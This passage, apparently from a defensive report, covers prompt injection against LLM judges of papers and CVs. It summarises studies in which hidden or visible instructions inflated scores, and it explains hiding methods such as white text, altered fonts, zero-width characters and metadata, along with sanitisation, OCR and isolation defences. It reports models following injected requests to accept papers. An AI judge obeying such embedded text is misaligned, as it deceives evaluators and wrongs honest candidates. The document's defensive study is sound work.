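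The combined prompt pushed DeepSeek's scores almost to the top of the scale. Of the 100 papers, 96 gained at least two points, the average length of the section on weaknesses fell by 88%, and the judge's stated confidence rose from 4.07 to the maximum of 5. A judge's high confidence therefore doesn't show that its verdict is safe from injection. After iteration every paper averaged 10, so the papers could no longer be ranked by score.

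GPT-5's scores barely changed with the combined prompt but moved 1.24 points with the outline. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had been trained to resist obvious commands to ignore instructions, so adding such a command to the request spoiled an attack that would otherwise have worked. They inferred this from the scores, and two published examples are consistent with it. In one, GPT-5 labelled the direct command untrustworthy in its reasoning and gave the paper its usual score of 5. In the other, it treated the request to accept as the user's wish and gave an 8 to a paper that normally averaged 5.

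The iterated figures may be inflated, because the researchers recorded the highest rating from any round. The best of three noisy scores tends to exceed the average even if nothing has improved. This hardly matters for DeepSeek or Gemini, whose gains are far too large for noise to explain. But GPT-5's 6.99 is almost the same as the 6.97 from the fixed outline, and part of it may come from picking the best round. Comparing it with the best of three clean reviews would have shown whether it does.

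Ratings of single papers are also noisy. Under the direct command, Gemini's mean rating fell slightly, but 14% of papers gained at least a point. Anyone who looked only at those papers would conclude that the injection worked. The study's standard deviations measure how much the average rating of 100 papers varied between runs (0.02 points for Gemini's clean reviews), so they don't show how much a single paper's rating varied.

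An author usually does not know which model will judge the paper, so the researchers also tried each model's best prompts on the others. Prompts developed on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek's mean score by 2.72 points, while those from DeepSeek raised GPT-5's by only 0.15. Prompts from Gemini raised GPT-5's by 1.04. Keeping the judging model secret may therefore give some protection, but not much if authors develop their prompts on a model that is hard to influence.

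Such a test is cheap. Zhou and colleagues estimate that reviewing 100 papers 23 times each, at December 2025 prices, costs about $104 with GPT-5 and $5 to $8 with the small open-weight models.

### How far the judges differ

The largest comparison of judges so far is by Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*. They selected 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, balanced by decision and research area. They had 12 models review each paper at temperature zero, both clean and with one hidden command, which a manipulated font displayed to human readers as ordinary text. Among the papers each model had scored below 8 when clean, they counted how many scores rose at all and how many reached 8 or more.

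With GPT-5.4, 9.5% of these papers rose and 1.78% reached 8. For Gemini 3 Flash, the study's text gives 75.95% and 70.89%, but its results for the three conferences put the share reaching 8 at 65.4%, 69.4% and 62.6%, which cannot average 70.89%. Weighting them by the number of low-scoring papers gives about 66%, and the same calculation for GPT-5.4 reproduces the published 1.78%. The figures in the text match those for an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at ICLR 2023, so they may have come from the wrong row. Either way, the gap between the two model families is very large. *INFUSE* found a similar difference on agent tasks, where 8.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.9% against a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. In Li and colleagues' test, the Claude model was also among the resistant ones and the Gemini model among the weak ones.

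The percentages still do not mean the same thing for every model, because each covers only the papers that the model scored below 8. GPT-5.4 is strict and scored between 88% and 97% of papers below 8, depending on the conference. Gemini 3 Flash scored only 13% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8, and the other 87% already had an 8 or more. The injection therefore raised only about 8% of all that year's papers to an 8 (0.133 × 0.626). Llama 3.3 70B is the extreme case of a lenient judge. All of its low-scoring ICLR 2023 papers rose, but there were only about ten of them.

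The papers that a strict judge scores low may also start further below 8. ICLR's scale has only the values 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, so a paper at 6 needs to rise one step to reach 8, while a paper at 3 needs to rise three. This could explain part of the gap in the share of papers reaching 8, but not why so few of GPT-5.4's papers rose at all.

The share of verdicts that flip also depends on the cutoff. On ICLR's form, 5 means marginally below the acceptance threshold and 6 marginally above it, so a paper that an injection moved from 5 to 6 would have crossed the conference's own line without counting in the share that reached 8. With GPT-5.4-mini, no papers reached 8, but the scores of 22.1% of the low-scoring NeurIPS papers went up.

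Li and colleagues did not compare two clean runs, so it is unclear how many of the small increases are noise. Their figures for softened criticism have the same problem. After the injection, about a third of GPT-5.4's reviews and around 40% of Claude Haiku 4.5's listed fewer weaknesses, although both models' scores were fairly stable. If the number of weaknesses varies randomly between runs, it should fall in many cases even without an injection. The study would need to report how often the number rose.

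A further experiment on Gemini 3 Flash, with ICLR 2023 papers, varied the injection. Changing only the wording moved the share of low papers reaching 8 between 31.6% and 100%. The share was 87.3% with the injection at the bottom of the paper and 48.1% with it in the middle. Repeating the instruction up to nine times did not help. Zhou and colleagues had found almost no effect of position on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a tester should try more than one position rather than assume that either result will carry over. Results from one batch of texts also may not hold for the next. With GPT-4o-mini, the share reaching 8 was 91.9% for ICLR 2023 and 25.8% for ICLR 2025.

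### Comparisons and other languages

When a judge picks the better of two answers, the tester should run each pair in both orders, because some judges favour an answer for its position. Li, Xu and colleagues did so, pairing each deliberately poor answer with a good reference answer. Their strongest attack succeeded 94.55% of the time when the judge gave a score and 51.06% of the time when it chose between answers. These rates measure different things, so they don't show that comparison halves the risk. Any corrected rise in score counted as a success, whereas in a comparison the poor answer had to win. The pairwise rate also includes pairs that the judge would have got wrong without an attack, and a judge that always chose the first answer would produce a rate of 50%.

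The type of task had a clearer effect. On average across three attacks and four judges, the poor answer beat the reference in 69.6% of comparisons of text summaries but only about 30% of comparisons in logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, where an answer is more plainly right or wrong. In a smaller trial with one model, the attacked answer won less often when the judge chose from three candidates instead of two.

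Maloyan and colleagues tested two small open models of three billion parameters each. A plainly worded injection flipped about 5% of comparisons, while text that an optimisation program had tuned against the model flipped 31% to 32%. The researchers did not swap the order of the answers, so some of these flips may depend on that order.

The language of the injection can matter as much as its wording. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models judge whether passages were relevant to a search query, and inserted instructions in eight languages. Without an injection, GPT-OSS-20B rated 22% of passages higher than human assessors did. The rate was 69% with an English instruction, 38% with a Russian one, and 18% with a Swahili one, no worse than the baseline. For Qwen3-32B, the rate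 rose from 26% without an injection to 54% with English and 62% with Russian. The differences probably reflect how well each model handles each language, though the experiment did not test this.

Translating an attack does not reliably strengthen it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that 74% of attack texts against an agent based on Gemini 2.0 worked less well after translation, although some weak ones improved. An exam board in a bilingual region should still test attacks in both languages, and in any other that its candidates commonly write in.

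### Results for newer models

Newer models have superseded most of the models tested in these experiments, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results still matter to organisations that run an older or open-weight model. For anyone choosing a judge today, they mainly show how much two models of the same generation can differ.

Most published tests of newer models concern agents. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 is good at resisting injections that arrive directly in a chat, but weaker against those in outside content, which would include a submission being marked. Neither result shows how often an injection would change the mark a model gives.

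Two recent tests come closer to evaluation. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested models on compliance documents. On average, injections succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 55.8% against GPT-4o. Commands to override the instructions never worked on Sonnet 5, and three other kinds worked at most 5% of the time, so some remaining kind must have worked much more often to produce that average. Injections that falsified content succeeded every time against GPT-4o. Falsification is closer to what a dishonest author wants from a judge than extracting data or breaking the output format, so the average probably understates how vulnerable GPT-4o would be as a judge.

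*RubricReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewing system that asks many narrow questions about a paper instead of requesting one overall opinion. A fixed injection moved the system's mean rating by 0.02 points and the other tested systems' mean ratings by 0.10 to 1.03 points. The result is promising but needs a harder test, because the system's developers ran the comparison themselves and used a single blunt command of the kind that many models now resist.

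### What a passed test leaves open

Passing a test shows resistance only to the injections it included. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 would have looked almost immune if tested with only the combined prompt, but the outline moved its scores six times as far. A sensible set of injections would include direct commands, polite requests, false reviewing guidelines and demands for a particular score, in more than one position in the file. Even if none of 100 independent trials flips the verdict, the true rate for the same kind of text and injection could still be about 3%.

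An injection's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on that model, which has since been superseded, succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. The last figure is below the 99% expected if attempts were independent, but a single trial would still greatly understate the risk from repeated attempts. Later tests should include adaptive attacks.

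Results may not transfer between settings, even when the model is the same. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system that operates a graphical interface, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt without safeguards. Both tests were of agents, but for a judge, a comparable change of setting might be a new file converter or a longer prompt.

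An injection can also make a judge worse at its task even when the judge doesn't follow it. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed few of the attacks in *INFUSE*, but its success rate on its intended task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when they were present. In an evaluation, a similar effect could lower a good text's score, and a test that counts only score increases would not detect this. The test has to be repeated whenever the model, the prompt or the file conversion changes, and providers sometimes update hosted models without changing the name.

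## Cleaning the input: what it removes and what gets through

Sanitisation means removing or neutralising suspicious content before the judge reads a text. It works best against hidden instructions, because these depend on a difference between what software extracts from a file and what a person sees on the page. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, showed this difference with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge, but the PDF also contained a hidden sixth problem. Two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, ignored some odder hidden requests, but both included the sixth problem in their worked answers, even though they remarked that it was not on the visible quiz. Howard ran each version of the quiz only once per assistant, so the experiment gives no failure rate.

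### Two versions of one page

A PDF describes a page as a series of drawing commands. Each command puts character codes at a position, and the font supplies a shape for each code. Software that extracts text ignores the shapes and looks up the codes in a separate table of letters. It may also use replacement text attached to a passage, for example to help a screen reader. People rely on the extracted text to search a document, copy from it or listen to it. The PDF standard does not require this text to match what the page displays, as Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*.

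Liu and Ming identified 25 ways in which the page and the extracted text can differ, and tested them on 16 PDF tools and seven commercial AI services. Every service was vulnerable to at least 12. Newer models have replaced the ones they tested, but the conversion software seems to matter more than the model. Three Claude models of different strengths were vulnerable to the same 15, while GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's interface and 17 through Microsoft's cloud service. An organisation that upgrades its judge model may therefore keep the same weakness.

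The extra text in these tests contained false statements, not instructions, and the models usually repeated them as part of the document. An author could presumably use the same gap to give the judge a result that is not in the visible paper.

### What to look for

The most familiar kind is text that a reader of the page cannot see: white type on a white background, type too small to read, or text that lies off the page, behind a picture or in a layer that is switched off. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) used web searches and known cases to find 113 documents with such hidden prompts, including 42 preprints and 65 CVs. Almost all the CVs told the model to recommend the candidate or something similar. Hidden prompts in CVs therefore occur in practice, though nobody knows whether any of these CVs reached a model.

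An author can also hide a message inside ordinary black text by encoding it in invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some characters that have no width.

Text in a figure may be a text object placed over the picture, like the tiny box that Brown found in the SSRN preprint, and extraction will pick it up. If the words are part of the picture itself, only a system that processes images will read them.

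A PDF carries metadata, such as title and keyword fields, in addition to its pages. This metadata matters only if the software passes it to the judge. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) lists similar hiding places in web pages, including image descriptions and accessibility labels.

Commands hidden with fonts are the hardest to spot by eye. Li and colleagues used a font that could display a line as ordinary copyright information, while text extraction produced an instruction to write only a positive review. The page shows no suspicious gap or odd colour. According to *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025), none of 60 antivirus products flagged fonts of this type. Finding them requires reading the displayed page or inspecting the font's tables.

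Finally, the extracted words can be in a different order from those on the page. If the page has columns, extraction may follow the order in which the file stores the text, which can attach an answer to the wrong question even when no text is hidden.

### Phrase searches and formatting rules

The simplest check searches the extracted text for wording typical of injections. It takes almost no compute and works however the words were hidden, as long as extraction recovers them. Murray's tool, also called PhantomLint, has a list of ten phrases and looks for passages with a similar meaning. An author can get past such a list with a request unlike those on it. The search also flags honest papers that quote injections.

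Formatting rules check the PDF for white or tiny type, text positioned off the page and hidden layers. They have to run before the text is extracted, because plain text doesn't record colour, size or position. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) compared several detectors on artificial one-page PDFs. A simple set of rules had an F1 score of 0.62, where F1 combines the share of injections caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. A classifier that assessed only the meaning of the extracted text found 25% of the injected files.

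A detector that combined the PDF's structure with its text missed only 2 of 973 injected files and raised 78 false alarms on 1,946 harmless ones. Half of the harmless files were lookalikes, meant to stop the detector from relying on traces of how the researchers had made the files. The accuracy reported for the lookalikes and injected files together implies that nearly all the false alarms were among the lookalikes, at a rate of about 8%. The rate in real use would therefore depend on how many honest submissions have unusual formatting. The detector also did badly on some hiding methods that were missing from its training. When the initial letters of the text spelled out the message, it ranked the injected file above its harmless twin only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance.

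Filters built into products cover less than their descriptions might suggest. OpenDataLoader, a PDF converter that advertises protection against prompt injection, removed tiny text and switched-off layers in Liu and Ming's test but let white text through. The Kimi service dropped most hidden paragraphs but usually let through a few hidden characters added to a visible line, and these were enough to change the answer to a question.

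Liu and Ming wrote their own scanner, which takes under 0.3 seconds per paper. It flagged all 25 of their test files, but they had designed its rules for those files. On 4,722 published academic papers, the rules for hidden text flagged 0.11%, while the rules for fonts flagged 6.8%, or about 320 papers. They checked 30 of the font alarms by hand and found them all harmless. Most were caused by LaTeX, the typesetting system that many scientists use. A hidden-text alarm is a good reason to hold a file until someone has looked at it, but a font alarm justifies only a closer automatic check. If an exam board or journal held every file with a font alarm, it would delay many honest papers written in LaTeX.

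Some hidden text is legitimate. Scanning software often puts an invisible text layer over the picture of a page so that people can search it, and deleting that layer leaves the judge with nothing to read. Conference organisers also sometimes hide text to catch reviewers who use chatbots. *IntraGuard* (2026) describes one technique that gives this text the same size and position as normal text, so rules about size and position would not find it. Organisers who hide text should clean the author's upload before adding their own.

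### Filtering characters

Character filtering deletes or replaces invisible characters and takes almost no time. It should run before the phrase search, because an invisible character inside a stock phrase can prevent an exact match.

The danger from invisible characters depends partly on whether the judge can run code. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, collected 8,308 answers from five models, all of them now fairly old. Without tools or hints, the models followed the encoded message at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code but had no hints, they followed it 0% to 11% of the time. With both code and full decoding instructions, the rate reached 98% to 100% for the most susceptible models. Those instructions were in the operator's prompt, which an essay writer does not control. A judge that only returns a mark has little need to run code, so switching that ability off is an easy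 precaution.

Deleting all invisible characters would damage legitimate text. Graves warns that some Indian scripts and many emoji require them. Thai, Khmer and Burmese use a zero-width space to mark where a line may break, according to *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a project for cleaning scanned books. The project removes this character anyway, as is common, because scanning software inserts it inconsistently. A stronger form of normalisation also replaces special characters with plain equivalents, which turns x² into x2. *Institutional Books* uses that form only to compare passages, not for the text it publishes. Similarly, a judge marking mathematics should be given the text without these replacements. It also helps to record what the filter removed. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw and normalised text and raising an alert when they differ in suspicious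 characters.

### Reading the page instead of the file

A stronger method ignores the text layer. Software renders each page as an image, and optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image back into text, so the defender does not need to know how the author hid anything. White text, off-page text and invisible characters leave nothing legible on the image. If a font has been altered to display different words from those in the text layer, OCR reads only the displayed words.

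An organisation cannot tell from a product's name whether it works this way. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) gave the same hidden prompts to several tools. Mistral OCR extracted the white and tiny text from the PDF but not from an image of the page. ChatGPT also picked up the hidden text, while Google's Gemini website did not. Liu and Ming later found that none of their 25 techniques worked on the Gemini website in files of up to 80 pages, but 21 worked in a file of 120 pages, with no sign that the website had changed its method. Many doctoral theses are longer than 120 pages, so an organisation should render the pages itself or test the service on its longest files.

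Rendering and OCR took more than 20 seconds per paper in Liu and Ming's comparison. At that rate, one machine would need over 55 hours for 10,000 papers, while their scanner would need less than an hour. Damage to honest text is a bigger problem. OCR can misread formulas, tables, accented letters and small type, and it discards image descriptions that an author wrote for blind readers. A candidate may lose marks because of a misread exponent, and no alert would flag the error.

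OCR can also read text that a person would miss. Murray found that it could read nearly white type, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before applying OCR. A system that skips this step may pass such text on.

### Comparing the two versions

Software can compare the extracted text with the OCR text and flag words that appear only in the extracted version. Unlike replacing the extracted text with the OCR text, this preserves formulas and evidence of any hidden prompt. PhantomLint found the hidden prompt in all 26 of Murray's artificial test documents and all 113 real ones. It flagged none of six documents whose prompts were visible.

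However, PhantomLint's perfect detection on this sample is weaker evidence than it looks, because Murray collected most of the real documents by searching for stock phrases, several of which were also on the tool's list. The tool uses OCR only on passages that resemble the list, so it would miss a hidden request in unfamiliar words.

The false-alarm rate is more informative. PhantomLint flagged three of the 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, or 0.092%, all because OCR had failed on unusual letters or very small type. It found no real injections, although the organisers had reported some among accepted papers. Their authors may have removed the injections from the final versions, or PhantomLint may have missed them. The tool took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop.

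Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It*, proposed a defence in two layers. The first compares extracted text with OCR text and screens it for instruction-like wording. The second makes small changes to the input and checks whether the judge's output stays stable. In their December 2025 test, the first layer correctly classified ten attacked and ten clean papers. They reported no results for the second layer. The sample is so small that a method that missed a quarter of all attacks would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The researchers also planted all ten attacks themselves, so the test provides little evidence of how well the defence detects other people's hiding methods.

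Comparing every passage, not only suspicious ones, would catch unfamiliar wording. But every misread formula would count as a difference, and Murray's low false-alarm rate would no longer apply. A reasonable compromise is to ignore differences of a few symbols and hold any file in which a run of ordinary words is missing from the page. That would catch most hidden sentences but miss a change to a single digit. A comparison that checks only for missing words, as PhantomLint's does, will also miss changes in word order.

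### One paper through the chain

Suppose an author submits a 12-page physics paper containing seven requests for a good review, each placed in a different way. Suppose also that each cleaning step works as intended.

| Where the request is | Does ordinary extraction pass it on? | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| White type, stock wording | Yes | Phrase search or colour rule |
| Tiny type, unfamiliar wording | Yes | Size rule |
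| Invisible characters | Yes | Character filter |
| Keyword field in the metadata | Only if the software includes metadata | Leaving metadata out |
| A line that the font displays as a copyright notice | Yes | OCR, or comparison with the page |
| Small but legible print in a figure's image | No | Nothing |
| Last paragraph, in ordinary type | Yes | Nothing |

Rendering and OCR alone would have dealt with the first five rows. The other checks are still useful because they show which method the author used, which a misconduct panel will want to know.

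Two requests remain. One of them, the print inside the figure, would not have reached a judge that read only the text layer. OCR usually reads words in pictures too, so this step added one injection while removing others. Software can leave figures out of the OCR text, but then the judge also loses the labels on the graphs. The comparison would probably also flag a few equations that OCR had misread, and someone would have to check and approve them.

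### Text that anyone can see

Liu and Ming define the goal of conversion as text that contains no important claim that is absent from the visible page or contradicts it, and that omits nothing important on the page. Perfect cleaning would give the judge exactly what a person can see, including any visible instructions. Better OCR cannot help, because it only reproduces those instructions more accurately.

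*What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of visible commands in documents that a model used to answer questions. The small open model Qwen3-VL-8B carried out commands to add or reformat text in 71% of cases when given the original text, 42% when given an OCR transcript, and 1% when given the page as an image. The model could often transcribe commands that it did not carry out, so illegibility does not explain the 1% figure.

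Giving the judge page images therefore has a benefit beyond removing hidden text, but the benefit varies with the model and the command. When the command was to replace the answer, which is closer to what a dishonest author wants from a judge, the same model still obeyed in 78% of cases with images, while GPT-5-nano obeyed in 1%. Larger type made Qwen more likely to comply. If an attacker could try eight versions of a command to add or reformat text, most of the advantage of images disappeared for Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Images also made Qwen much worse at questions that required combining two passages. Its score with images was only 62% of its score with text, though most of the other models lost little or nothing.

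Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, found a similar pattern when they tested ten models against attacks meant to trigger an unauthorised action. Their method draws text as an image before the model reads it. On document tasks, the strongest adaptive attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 mini 100% of the time with text and 17.8% with images. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 98.2% and 10.7%. The method does not protect against attacks that are already images. For PDFs, the software has to render the original page, because an image drawn from the extracted text would show the hidden words too.

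A busy examiner may not read all the visible text, and could miss a request in a footnote on page 40. Cleaning software could delete visible requests too, but it would have to decide which sentences an author may address to a reader. Authors also praise their own work without giving any instruction, and papers normally include claims that their results are a major advance.

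## Checking where a text comes from: what it can and cannot settle

Cleaning leaves visible requests in place, so another option is to check where the text comes from. A provenance check establishes who wrote a text, how it arrived and whether anyone altered it. In an evaluation, this can mean checking that a file is the one the author submitted, working out who wrote each part of it, or establishing whether an instruction came from the evaluator. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. For example, a CV with a valid digital signature may still contain a hidden request for a top score.

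### Is this the file the author submitted?

An organisation can check whether a file has changed since it arrived by using a hash, the kind of checksum that an investigator should save after finding an injection. The standard function SHA-256 turns the bytes of a file into a code of 64 characters. The organisation calculates the code when the file arrives, stores it where nobody who handles the file can change it, and sends the author a copy as a receipt. Anyone can later repeat the calculation on their copy of the file. If the codes match, the file is the same for all practical purposes, because nobody has published a feasible way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

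The receipt protects authors as well. A file may pass through a recruiter who reformats it, a conversion service or conference staff, and any of them could add text. With a receipt, an author whose paper carried one of the NeurIPS organisers' prompts could have proved that the reviewers' copy differed from the file they had uploaded. The same check would also reveal the change if a rival planted an instruction to reject the paper.

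A hash mismatch proves little by itself, because saving a PDF again may change a date in the metadata, and with it the whole hash, without changing a word of the text. To find out what changed, software has to extract the text of both versions and list the words that appear in only one of them. This is especially useful for revisions. For the retracted Taylor & Francis article, a comparison with the first version would probably have listed the added prompt, whatever its colour. If the journal that published Brown's SSRN preprint still has the submitted file, the same comparison would show whether the reviewers received the hidden text box.

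### Who wrote each part?

A digital signature ties a hash to an identity. The signer has two linked keys and keeps one private. Software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this content, but not that the signer wrote or even read it. The PDF format allows additions after signing, and the signature on the original bytes remains valid, so the software also has to confirm that the signature covers the whole file.

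Content credentials, a standard from the industry coalition C2PA, attach a signed history to a file, including the program or device that made it and later edits. For a manuscript, the history might show that a word processor exported the PDF on a certain day, but not who wrote a given passage. Software can also strip the history out, and most honest authors won't have added one, so nothing can be inferred from its absence.

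Joint work makes attribution harder. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a label that lists everyone who could have written to a document. When software combines two documents, it also combines the lists:

{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

The result identifies the possible writers of the combined text, but not who wrote a given line. A journal investigating a paper with five authors has much the same problem. Its logs show which account uploaded the file, but only the edit history of the authors' shared document might show which account added the passage, and when. The person who added it may have pasted it in with a template without noticing it. These records are still worth keeping, because not every author will admit to adding a prompt.

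### Did the instruction come from the evaluator?

The organisation can easily tell where each piece of text comes from, since it wrote its own instructions and its software can track which text it inserted. It is harder to make that information affect how the model treats the text, because the model processes everything as one sequence.

An early proposal, *Signed-Prompt* (2024), was to replace the operator's commands with signed versions and adapt the model to treat unsigned commands as something unrelated. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, uses cryptographic signatures. Software wraps each part of the prompt in tags that state its type, source, time and trust rating, and then calculates

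signature = Sign(private key, H(content, labels))

where H is a hash function. A gateway checks every signature before the prompt reaches the model. If a candidate's essay contains a fake end marker followed by a fake "trusted" section, the fake section has no valid signature and the gateway rejects the prompt. This fixes a real weakness of plain-text markers, which anyone can imitate.

But a request in ordinary words doesn't forge anything. The organisation's own software labels it untrusted, signs it along with the rest of the essay, and passes it to the model. The defence then depends on whether the model follows the label. In Peh's test, on models from two providers, attacks succeeded in 260 of 300 cases without the fences and in none of 300 with them. The models could not verify signatures and relied on the prompt's explanation of the labels, so that explanation must have stopped the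 attacks that forged nothing. Peh did not test attacks that try to persuade the model by argument. Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, but that too depends on whether the model applies the ranking.

### Separating control from data

A stronger approach limits what the system can do even if an injection succeeds. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can use by name without receiving their contents.

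*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, identifies a gap in this design, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An injection in the notes cannot change the plan, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. To prevent this, the DeepMind system, CaMeL, has the privileged model write its plan as a short program. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Any value calculated from an untrusted one is also untrusted. Before each use of a tool, a rule checks the labels. For example, a rule might allow an email only to a trusted address.

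For a journal, the program could be very short:

```
paper = open_submission(1042)
score = ask_isolated_model("Rate this paper from 1 to 10",
                           paper, output = 1..10)
record_score(1042, score)
```

The journal's staff can write this themselves, because the steps are the same whatever the paper contains. If the paper includes an instruction to open another author's file or email someone the reviewers' names, the isolated model can't carry it out, because it can only return a number. But if the journal let the model read the submission number from the first page, an author could put a rival's number there and get a bad score recorded against the rival. This is the same problem as with Bob's address, and a rule that accepts submission numbers only from the journal's own database prevents it.

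FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, tracks labels in a similar way. It lets the planning model see trusted data and hides only the untrusted parts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of CaMeL's whole program before it runs. A journal could use such a check to confirm in advance that no decision letter goes out until an editor has approved it.

These designs reduce the number of tasks that general-purpose agents complete. With OpenAI's o1, now an old model, FIDES completed 54% to 68% of benchmark tasks, depending on the setting, while an unprotected agent completed 70% to 96%. A fixed review procedure should lose much less, because no model has to plan around hidden data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on the same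 benchmark under attack, against 84% without the defence, and used nearly three times as many tokens. No injection of the kinds CaMeL covers succeeded.

As Narisetty and colleagues warn, most of this evidence comes from static attacks. They ran an adaptive test of a related defence, Progent, which checks each use of a tool against a set of rules. Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote with Progent in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they used one small model and one attack template.

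The labels can also be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues mention users who paste outside text into their own requests, so the system trusts that text. An editor could make the same mistake by pasting an author's cover letter into the judge's instructions, as could an exam board by using last year's scripts as worked examples. Text without a label should be treated as untrusted, but Narisetty and colleagues say the deployed form of FIDES treats it as trusted.

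Strict rules may also block legitimate work. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *RATION* that agents often need to act on something they discover during a task, and that this is hard to distinguish from manipulation. For instance, a reviewing system might need to open the code that a paper links to, and only the author's text gives the address. The journal could allow this and treat whatever the system downloads as part of the author's text. It should also cap the number of downloads because, as Du and colleagues note, individually permitted actions can together cause harm.

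### Keeping submissions apart

A judge without tools hardly needs a special interpreter, but it can get one of the main benefits by reading each submission separately. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) compares several designs for a CV screener. If one model reads all the CVs together, one CV can include an instruction to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. In a safer design, an isolated model reads each CV and returns only a score or a few fixed fields, such as years of experience, and ordinary software ranks the results. An instruction in a CV can still raise that CV's score, but it can't change anyone else's.

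Even if the judge reads each application in isolation, one that contains an injected instruction may displace a better applicant when places are limited, although the better applicant's score stays the same. Isolation also rules out direct comparisons, because the judge has to read both texts together to compare them. An organisation that prefers comparisons has to accept that either text may contain an instruction about the other.

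Separate calls don't help if something carries text from one to the next. A judge that keeps notes could, when it reaches the two-hundredth paper, read a note that the first paper influenced. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command-line system for agents that stores labels with files, so the restrictions still apply in later sessions. For most judges, deleting the notes after each submission would be simpler.

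An injection could also spread through written reviews, by making one model write an instruction into a review that a second model then summarises. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) deals with injections that cross from one agent to another like this. One solution is a version of CaMeL for several agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes it as sending trusted instructions and outside data through separate channels. Passing on only numbers is safer still, but editors usually need the reasons too.

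### The verdict still depends on the author's text

The strictest rule would allow an important action only if every value in it came from a trusted source. Recording a score is an important action, and the score is derived from the author's text, so this rule would block every score. The journal has to make an exception for the score, which is enough to let a dishonest author manipulate it with instructions in the text.

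The designers of these systems acknowledge this limit. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper explicitly says that stopping attacks that only change text is not one of the system's goals. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as inconsequential by default, which suits many assistants but not a judge, whose answer to the user is the verdict.

This also affects how to read the FIDES results. Costa and colleagues report no successful injections with the rules switched on, but they left out several kinds of success that the benchmark had counted, including injections that only altered the wording of an answer. In the benchmark's travel tasks, for example, an injection tells the model to recommend a particular place as gorgeous and worth a visit. Such an unearned recommendation is the closest thing in the benchmark to an inflated mark. Costa and colleagues do not try to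 prevent it, though they note that the system could show the user a label marking the text as untrusted, or block the text.

Restricting the form of the verdict doesn't solve the problem either. A choice among n permitted answers carries at most log₂ n bits of information, so a whole-number mark from 0 to 10 carries about 3.5 bits and a yes-or-no answer carries one. Costa and colleagues suggest that a system might safely act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because the text can influence only that one bit. This works against an attacker who wants to insert a command, but not against an author who wants a text accepted, because the decision to accept or reject is itself one bit.

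Beurer-Kellner and colleagues play down the remaining risk by observing that a particularly good-looking CV could also raise an applicant's rank. They argue similarly that tricking an invoice-finding assistant into accepting a false invoice achieves no more than sending it a real one. The argument is reasonable for invoices but fails for evaluation. A screener is supposed to rank applicants by their qualifications, and it fails to do so if an injection can raise an applicant's rank just as well.

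### An authentic text can still be hostile

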